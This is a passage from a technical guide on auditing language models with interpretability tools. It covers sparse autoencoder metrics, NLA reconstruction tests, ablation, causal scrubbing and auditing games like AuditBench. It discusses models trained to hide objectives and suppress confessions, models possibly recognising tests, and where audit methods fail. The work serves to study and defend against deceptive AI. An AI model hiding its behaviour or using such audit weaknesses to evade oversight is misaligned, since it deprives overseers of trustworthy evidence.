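Suppose one SAE scores 0.05 higher than another. On SCR with 500 features, the minimum reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086, so the auditor should treat the gap as noise. On sae-probes with *k* = 5, the minimum is 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008, and the gap is about six times that.

Averaging *S* runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to *t* × *s* × √(2/*S*), where *t* now has 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.27*s* for three runs and 1.46*s* for five. (Chanin's text gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which omit the formula's factor of √2.) With five runs of each SAE, the threshold for SCR with 500 features falls to 0.032, so a gap of 0.05 between the averages would exceed it.

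The auditor should estimate *s* from the SAE under audit, because it can vary widely between SAEs. In Chanin's tables, *s* for SCR with 500 features is 0.007 for an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 for one on GPT-2, a much wider range than the paper's suggested variation of up to about a factor of two. The corresponding thresholds are 0.028 and 0.236, so a gap of 0.05 would be meaningful only for the first SAE.

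A test at the 95% confidence level also raises a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons between equally good SAEs. If a developer compares two SAEs on 20 measures and reports only the measure that shows a significant gap, that gap may well be due to chance, so the auditor should ask for all the results.

### Scores during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs of clearly different designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Scores for reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation improved with training. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test switched off 50 or more features, although it rose with 10 or fewer. SCR fell for all four with 50 or more features, and for two of them even at the usual setting of 10.

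Chanin takes these declines as a sign that the measures are faulty. That assumes more training makes an SAE better, which isn't guaranteed. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs became less useful for some tasks as training continued, so their falling scores were informative. The case against TPP and SCR therefore also needs the evidence from synthetic data.

A harder test is to separate SAEs that are nearly alike, which is usually what a developer choosing between two versions has to do. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant rather than the seed or the point in training. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Pure noise would exceed that level less than once in 1,000 trials. The seven were squared error, FVE, cosine similarity between activation and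 reconstruction, the share of features in use, sae-probes with *k* = 1 and *k* = 5, and RAVEL's overall score. The first three measure almost the same thing, so the seven scores amount to fewer than seven independent measures. For the proxy model's loss and KL divergence, the variant accounted for only 16% and 12% of the variation.

For nine scores, a different variant won with each of the three seeds. Three random picks from four variants would all differ 38% of the time, so this disagreement is less serious than it seems. Still, it shows that a developer could easily get a different answer by retraining.

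### Scores against known features

Chanin compared scores with true quality by training 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin measured true quality by pairing each SAE feature with a different known feature and averaging the cosine similarities. A rank correlation of 1 means that a score ranks the SAEs in the same order as true quality, and −1 means the reverse order.

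Sparse probing with 16 features had a correlation of 0.49 when the classifier had to recognize single known features and 0.87 when it had to recognize combinations of them. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting, so it was useless for ranking these SAEs. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at its usual setting but −0.64 with 500 features, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at the usual setting, an artificial SAE with perfect features got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

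Chanin recommends avoiding TPP and SCR, and the synthetic results support this better than the declines during training do. Sparse probing also fails to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones once scores are near the top. Almost every SAE recognized single features with over 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so they can't be validated on synthetic data. The results also come from one family of synthetic data, and real features may behave differently.

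### Scores for deliberately broken SAEs

An auditor can check a measure by applying it to an SAE that is known to be bad. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions in one SAE so that they belonged to the wrong features, and gave a second SAE random weights but the same average number of active features. These tests used fewer datasets than the repeat runs, so their scores are comparable only with one another.

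| SAE | Sparse probing, *k* = 5 | sae-probes, *k* = 5 | Automated interpretation | RAVEL, overall | SCR, top 10 | TPP, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions did not change the scores for sparse probing, sae-probes or automated interpretation, because these tests use only the encoder. A good sae-probes score is therefore no evidence that the SAE can reconstruct an activation or that editing a feature would have the expected effect. RAVEL detected the damage clearly. Chanin counts TPP as detecting it too, but its scores varied so much between the three runs that the drop from 0.046 to 0.004 is smaller than the minimum reliable difference.

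The SAE with random weights scored 0.745 on sae-probes. A developer who reported that figure alone could make a worthless SAE look adequate. The auditor should therefore check how far each score exceeds that of a random SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with near-random feature directions are a more demanding version of this control. In two other versions, either the feature directions or the encoder's weights stayed entirely random. In one comparison, the best of these partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Some of the partly random SAEs had features that fit labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

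Korznikov and colleagues conclude that partly random SAEs match fully trained ones, but their appendix supports a weaker claim. Of 30 comparisons, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on FVE, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on RAVEL. Training the whole SAE usually helps, but often too little to detect in a single run. For example, the gap of 0.03 on sparse probing is smaller than the minimum reliable difference of 0.035 that Chanin found for the same test on another SAE at the same layer of the same model. Korznikov and colleagues advise training the random baselines on the same data as the SAE under test, using several seeds, and reporting the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail.

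### A description of a random model

Another control trains the description as usual but randomizes the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks fit the label.

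In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest, the random versions scored lower. Another control used the trained model but replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers every time the token occurred. This control scored near chance, so the test does give low scores when there is no consistent pattern to find.

Random networks probably do well because their activations preserve some of the structure of the text. A feature that is active whenever a certain word appears can have an accurate label even if the model has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in random models mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. They claim only that a high average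 label score doesn't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

The developer should fit the same kind of description used in the audit to a randomly initialized copy of the model, then run the same analysis on the same transcripts. If an auditor reports that a "concealment" feature was active during a suspicious action, and a feature in the random copy is active at the same tokens, the original feature may only be responding to words in the transcript. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts so badly that replacing its activations barely changes its loss.

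### A simple probe on raw activations

The auditor should also compare the description with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly. A common choice is logistic regression. For an activation *h*, it estimates the probability that a property is present as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. To check a description of a coding agent, for instance, the auditor could label sessions in which the agent did or did not hide a failed test, train a probe on some of them, and train a second classifier on the SAE's features for the same sessions. Both then classify sessions that neither has seen.

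If the probe does much better than the SAE, the activation contains information that the SAE has lost or scattered across many features. If both are near chance, the property may not be readable at that layer, so finding no sign of it in the SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Probes often outperform SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers based on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, labels contained errors, or the test data differed from the training data. Chanin also cites a Google DeepMind report with similar findings on a safety-related task.

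SAEs are still useful because they may suggest properties that nobody thought to look for, while a probe can find only a property for which the auditor already has labelled examples. But once the auditor has a specific property in mind and enough examples, the developer should have to explain why the audit relies on an SAE instead of a probe. The probe needs checking too, since it may have learned a shortcut, such as session length.

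### A second, independently trained description

Repeating a test on the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't show whether its features depend on the random seed used in training. To check that, the developer has to train another SAE from a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for a feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Only 30% of the roughly 131,000 features were shared between SAEs that differed only in their seed. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active, was less consistent across seeds than an older design. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to break up an activation, not a full list of the features the model really uses.

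*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes how to count shared features, following Paulo and Belrose:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every feature direction in one SAE and every direction in the other, ignoring signs.
2. Pair the features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Do the same with the encoder's weights.
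4. Count a feature as shared if both pairings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7.

Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart, so even a shared feature may differ noticeably between the SAEs.

The new seed must also change the starting weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs had appeared more stable only because the compared runs began from the same weights. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. After 10% of training, one of their SAEs had already reached an FVE of 0.82, but most of its feature directions were still close to their starting values. Two SAEs with the same starting weights could therefore agree for reasons unrelated to the model.

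A feature that fails to reappear may still be meaningful. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another SAE. Stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction and prediction performance. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of activation space in different SAEs, even though the individual directions differed.

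For example, suppose one SAE covers three dimensions with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3. The two sets can represent exactly the same activations, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no features count as shared under the 0.7 threshold.

If a presence claim rests on one feature, the auditor should look for a matching feature in the second SAE and check that it is active in the same places. If there is no match, the auditor should compare groups of features before dismissing the finding. Instability is a bigger concern for an absence claim, because the two SAEs are least likely to learn the same feature for rare patterns, and a backdoor trigger could be one of these. Finding nothing with the second SAE either adds some reassurance, but less than two independent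 searches would, because both SAEs were trained on the same data with an objective that gives rare features little weight.

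## Testing whether the explanation predicts what the model does

Anthropic's public introduction to NLAs counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But mostly false text can also lead to an accurate reconstruction, so an auditor needs tests that a wrong explanation would fail. The options, from weakest to strongest, are reversing a claim in the NLA text, predicting how the model will respond to an edited prompt, and changing the model's activations directly.

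### Reversing a single claim

Reversing a claim shows whether the reconstruction depends on it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, uses this procedure:

1. Pick one specific claim from the NLA text, such as that a story takes place at a market.
2. Change only that claim, for example from a market to a school.
3. Rebuild the activation from both versions of the text.
4. Compare both reconstructions with the real activation.

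The comparison uses cosine similarity, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

*r* = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and unrelated activations. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if reversing it lowers *r* by more than a set threshold.

For a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the average *r* on web text was 0.84. Yet only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and the share was similarly low at thresholds of 0.02 (4.2%) and 0.10 (1.6%). Paraphrasing the whole text left *r* at 0.75, but masking its content words cut *r* to 0.04. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on the text's general subject and little on individual details.

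The 2.1% is a lower bound because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. When an activation was known to encode a topic, the score identified that topic only 28% of the time. If the test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

Careless edits can make the result look much better. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68% of the time, compared with 99% for another. The less reliable editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. An auditor should check a sample of the edits by hand, or replace the claim's words with neutral filler, which gave almost the same results in Dingeto's comparison.

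If *r* hardly changes, the reconstruction score does not support that claim. The claim may still be true, but the auditor needs other evidence for it.

### Reconstructions that depend on false wording

A large drop in *r* does not show that a claim is true either. Dingeto trained small transformers on stories built from a template, so that the content of every story was known, and then trained NLAs on them. One NLA text reached an *r* of 0.94 although most of its details were wrong:

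| Detail | NLA text | Story | Drop in *r* after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object | mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity | paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| Thing found | shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three false details were grounded, but the only correct one was not. The activity mattered most, but Dingeto took the activation before the story mentioned the activity, so the activation could not have contained that detail. The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently developed a private code in which a word such as "paint" stood for something other than its usual meaning.

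Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. To expose them, Dingeto repeated the test with a reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's text. For the details affected by codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded. An auditor who finds a grounded claim should therefore repeat the test with an independent reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing test might miss these codes, because a paraphrase of "mirror" still refers to a mirror.

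Dingeto found private codes in toy models and a similar pattern in the small language model Pythia-160M. The Qwen NLA had a different problem, because the activations seemed to contain few of the missing details. Private codes are therefore worth checking for in large models, though they have not been established there.

The score is also easy to manipulate. In a version of Pythia-160M, replacing a true word in the NLA text with a random false one lowered *r* by 0.173. When Dingeto chose the false word that lowered *r* the least, the drop was 0.022. Dingeto's remedy is to train the audited model so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations, which can't help an auditor whose model is already trained.

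### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

A more demanding test is whether the explanation predicts what the model would have done with a different prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-27B. A script contained a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. If the parameter names caused the error, changing them should prevent it. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error rate from 26 in 30 responses to 1 in 30.

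In an audit, the test has four steps:

1. Choose several edits, including some that the explanation implies will have no effect.
2. Have someone with the explanation predict the effect of each edit, and have someone else do so from the transcript alone.
3. Run the original and edited prompts many times each.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two sets of predictions.

The explanation fails if it does not improve the predictions, or if it is so vague that it fits any outcome. With 30 responses per prompt, the difference between two rates can have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so small changes may be due to chance.

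Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on a large scale. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts, mostly from real users, and then investigated each case with about 10 to 15 prompt edits. The researchers used these experiments to write claims that a given edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. The false claims were hard to dismiss because each had seemed plausible enough for Claude to test.

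A second model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also query an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). It could make up to five queries per claim, and each SAE or NLA query could cover up to 32 tokens.

The table shows AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

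| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. Predictions also did not improve when the audited model was Qwen3-8B. Allowing Opus more queries or tokens did not help.

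### Why the tools did not help

The tools usually described the factor that an edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the NLA text explicitly named the factor as the cause in only three. It contained weaker hints for 47% of these claims, but also for 30% of the claims where the edit had no effect. Adding the hints to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

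The NLA text mostly made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would not change the behaviour. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour, and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. This could mislead an auditor who wants to rule out a cause, because a tool that makes every factor look irrelevant would falsely reassure them.

In one case, Gemma had to look up a Twitch streamer's goals, but the user had not named a channel. It chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA text described the model as listing famous streamers. Opus therefore lowered its estimate, from 0.56 to 0.32, that changing the default would matter, but changing it stopped the behaviour completely.

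In another case, the NLA helped Opus predict Gemma's behavior. Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The NLA text gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't. Opus correctly concluded that Gemma would give the same recommendation even if the prompt stressed that the chatbot had to reply in natural language.

Supporters of NLAs can reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which auditors then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the NLA paper, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For the unexpected switches to Russian and other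 languages, Opus 4.5 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.1 did so in all 10. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have made the causes easier to guess. An auditor should still ask a language model for hypotheses before crediting an NLA with a discovery.

The researchers acknowledge an important limit of the study. Anyone who can run the model can test a prompt edit directly, without an explanation, and a full investigation cost about $1.90 in API fees, excluding the cost of running the audited model. Auditors need interpretability most where no clean edit exists, such as when they suspect that a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. The tools could be more useful there, and they have helped to find hidden behaviours that researchers implanted by fine-tuning.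 But because the tools failed on questions with known answers, auditors have reason to trust them less when the answer is unknown.

### Changing the component named in the explanation

The strongest test changes the model's internal state and checks whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 as its benchmark. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a "Texas" feature became active before it answered "Austin". When researchers suppressed this feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They would have had no reason to expect that answer if the feature had not represented the state.

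An auditor can test other explanations in the same way:

1. Write down which component the explanation names, and how the output should change without it.
2. Remove or alter that component in the original model, not in the proxy.
3. Do the same to randomly chosen components, matched in number, size and typical activity.
4. Check whether the predicted change occurs, and whether it is clearly larger than with the random components.

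The random control matters because almost any damage can change a model's output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) applied it to circuits for indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Cutting all the connections in the circuit reduced median accuracy across several models to 0.52, but cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98.

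An explanation fails if a random change has a similar effect to the targeted one, or if the targeted change merely makes the model incoherent. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for the one removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such backups in GPT-2 Small. Removing one component at a time identified them poorly, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.75, while a method that removed components in combination scored 0.94 to 0.97.

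### Faithfulness and completeness

Tests of a circuit measure what happens when it works alone and what happens when it is missing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls these properties faithfulness and completeness. Let *m* be a measure of the behaviour. Removing, or ablating, a component means replacing its activation with something uninformative, such as its average. Then:

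faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, but the first term becomes *m* measured with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

Suppose an auditor measures how far the score of a refusal exceeds that of a harmful answer. The lead is 4.0 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. Component A normally produces the refusal, and component B takes over if A is missing:

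| Proposed circuit | Lead with only the circuit intact | Lead with only the circuit ablated | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| A and B | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An auditor who checked only faithfulness could accept either "A causes the refusal" or "B causes the refusal", depending on which one the developer proposed. Checking completeness shows that both explanations are incomplete. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. One set of attention heads preserved accuracy well on its own, but removing it did much less damage than removing a rival set.

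### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests both whether a circuit is sufficient and whether the explanation of what its parts do is correct. Faithfulness measures only sufficiency. The auditor states what information each component carries, then replaces each component's activation with one from another input that should be equivalent according to the explanation. Components that supposedly don't matter get activations from random inputs. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

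Suppose a model receives two numbers from 0 to 9 and always correctly reports whether their sum is at least 10. A developer claims that component A records only whether the first number is 5 or more. To test this, the auditor can run the model on (9, 3) and replace A's activation with the one from an input that starts with 6. If the claim is right, the answer should stay "yes", because 9 and 6 are both 5 or more. If A carries the exact number, the model will compute 6 + 3 = 9 and wrongly answer "no".

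Over all possible inputs and replacements, accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. If the auditor instead takes A's activation from a random input, accuracy is 67%. The explanation therefore preserves (84 − 67)/(100 − 67), or about half, of the accuracy that depends on A. It is partly right, because A distinguishes large numbers from small ones, but it leaves out the exact value.

Few published circuits would pass such a test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained models specifically to have simple circuits and validated those circuits with mean ablation. It acknowledges that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that even part of that test was much harder to satisfy.

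### How the result depends on the replacement

An ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, and the choice of value can determine the result. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to have a neutral effect on the model. The later layers may never have received an activation of zero.

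*Circuit Condensation* found its circuits with resample ablation. When tested with mean ablation instead, two of its circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00, while one for another model scored 0.92. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits worked better on the group of inputs they were extracted from. With resample ablation, they had a small but statistically significant advantage in every model. With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the replacement activations, not from real specialisation.

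Resample ablation can also hide part of a circuit. In one coding task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, both prompts in each pair used the same variable name. Swapping activations between them left the name unchanged, so the test missed the part of the circuit that copied it. An auditor should choose prompts that differ in everything the circuit supposedly handles, fix the type of ablation before seeing any results, and repeat the test with at least one other type. If the conclusions differ, each applies only to the type of ablation that produced it.

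### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may pass even a well-designed test. *Circuit Condensation* checked every subset of some of its smaller circuits. For indirect object identification, a smaller subset also passed the faithfulness test in five of seven cases. Explanations can also conflict, as did the two accounts of group-operation networks that Wu and colleagues later tried to unify.

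Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for choosing between rival explanations. A good explanation should be simple, predict data that was not used to create it, and be hard to vary, which means that small changes would make it fit the data worse or become needlessly complicated. An explanation that its author can adjust to fit any result has little value in an audit.

The most useful experiment is one where competing explanations predict different results. In the refusal example, removing A should eliminate the lead if A causes the refusal and change nothing if B does. Removing A reduces the lead only from 4.0 to 3.2, so neither explanation is right on its own. If no available experiment can distinguish two explanations, auditors should claim only what the explanations have in common.

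### Whether NLAs explain or only identify

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score rewards NLA text for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. In their hypothetical example, the first part of a text states that the activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part states that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the second could be deleted without affecting the reconstruction. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish these versions because they predict different behaviour.

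Šekrst and Geld find some support for their view in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from NLA texts. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the subject contributed more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score depends on how close the wording comes to the activation, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closer. The results were noisy, and the experiment did not test any claim about the model's reasons, since all of the claims concerned the source text.

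The argument also applies to claims that a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Šekrst and Geld accept the indirect checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues as evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. But a state that represented artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded the same way, so the checks do not show that the model believed it was being tested.

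The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited NLA text and used it to steer Opus 4.6. The switch from "rabbit" to "mouse" is weak evidence, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and may simply have made that word more likely. The experiment on odd and even numbers is harder to dismiss. The researchers changed only "reward" to "penalty" in the text's claim about the model's reasons, and the model's behaviour changed in the predicted direction.

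Šekrst and Geld respond that the steering tested the claim, but the reconstruction score did not. They add that the edit may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt, so it does not prove that the original activation was a belief. They are right about the score, but the experiment also shows that an NLA, unlike a label or a plausible story, can turn a claim about reasons into an intervention that could fail.

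In one proposed test of an NLA explanation, the auditor edits the claim about the model's reasons and reconstructs the activation from both the original and the edited explanation. If the two reconstructions are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the claim, and the audit report should mark the claim as unverified. If they differ, the auditor adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The auditor should repeat this step with a random vector of the same length as a control.

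For example, if NLA text indicates that a model refused to blackmail someone because it suspected a test, the auditor could edit the suspicion out of the text and steer the model to match. If the model then blackmailed more often than under the random control, that would support the explanation. If its behaviour stayed the same, the explanation could be wrong or the steering too weak. To tell which, the auditor should first check that the steering method works on a claim whose effect is already known.

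## Trying the audit on models with known hidden behaviours

The tests in the previous section check claims about something the auditor found. When a search finds nothing and the auditor claims the fault is absent, the value of that absence claim depends on how often the same search succeeds on models that do have the fault. This rate is the method's sensitivity. Nobody can measure it on the deployed model, because nobody knows which hidden behaviours that model has. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they train a behaviour into a model, keep it secret from the auditors, and count how often the auditors find it.

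The auditor also needs the false-positive rate, which is the share of models without the behaviour that the method wrongly flags. A method that reports a hidden objective in every model has a sensitivity of 100% but can't distinguish models that have one from models that don't.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They trained a language model to exploit the flaws of a reward model and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

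*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability with SAEs as one of several techniques that contributed to this result, and reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. The game also included attacks that need only the model's outputs, such as making the model write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

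All four teams examined the same model, so their three successes don't establish a sensitivity of 75%. People also can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, rising to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. In one successful run, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed by testing the model.

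Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to the agent's successes, so an outside auditor who has an SAE but no training data can't assume the same success rate. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for the test, so the success rates may be too high. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the model, which lets outsiders try the audit themselves.

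### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing tools on many models instead of one. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most replies. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

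The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a model confessed, had another model rewrite the replies without the confession, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. They used either ordinary supervised fine-tuning or Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO suppressed confessions more effectively. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

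The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. Another model counted the run as a success if any guess captured the hidden behaviour. There were 16 runs for each pairing of audited model and tool, so each figure below summarizes 896 runs.

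| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

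The top three tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's outputs. In text completion, the model continues a document without any chat formatting. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a separate model generated 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

The benchmark also included five white-box tools, which read or change activations: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into token predictions. Their value depended on how the target had been trained. The easiest targets were models trained on documents and then trained not to confess by supervised fine-tuning. On these, ordinary chat succeeded in 40.2% of runs and the white-box tools in 46.9% on average. On models trained on transcripts and then given the same kind of fine-tuning, both figures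 were about 34%. On KTO models, the white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

Results on the easiest group may also overstate how well the best black-box tool works. That tool, text completion with generated prompts, found 86.6% of the behaviours in that group, but it works by having models write documents, and these models had learned their behaviours from documents. On the hardest group, whose models were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the tools found an average of 22.2% of the behaviours.

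SAEs helped little in any group. The SAE tool ran the target on 50 fixed prompts, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and used a language model to discard features that concerned only syntax or did not fit together. It did best on a model that criticized proposals to regulate AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model, along with 11 others, to choose the SAE tool's filter settings, so the result may overstate how well the tool works on an unfamiliar model.

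Implanting a behaviour can cause side effects that distort the test results. In an earlier version of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training examples mistakenly contained a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The affected models sometimes finished a reply and then invented the user's answer to it. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. Anyone who builds such models should check for side effects like this, because an auditor could use them to identify the altered model without finding the hidden behaviour.

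### Why useful evidence may not help the auditor

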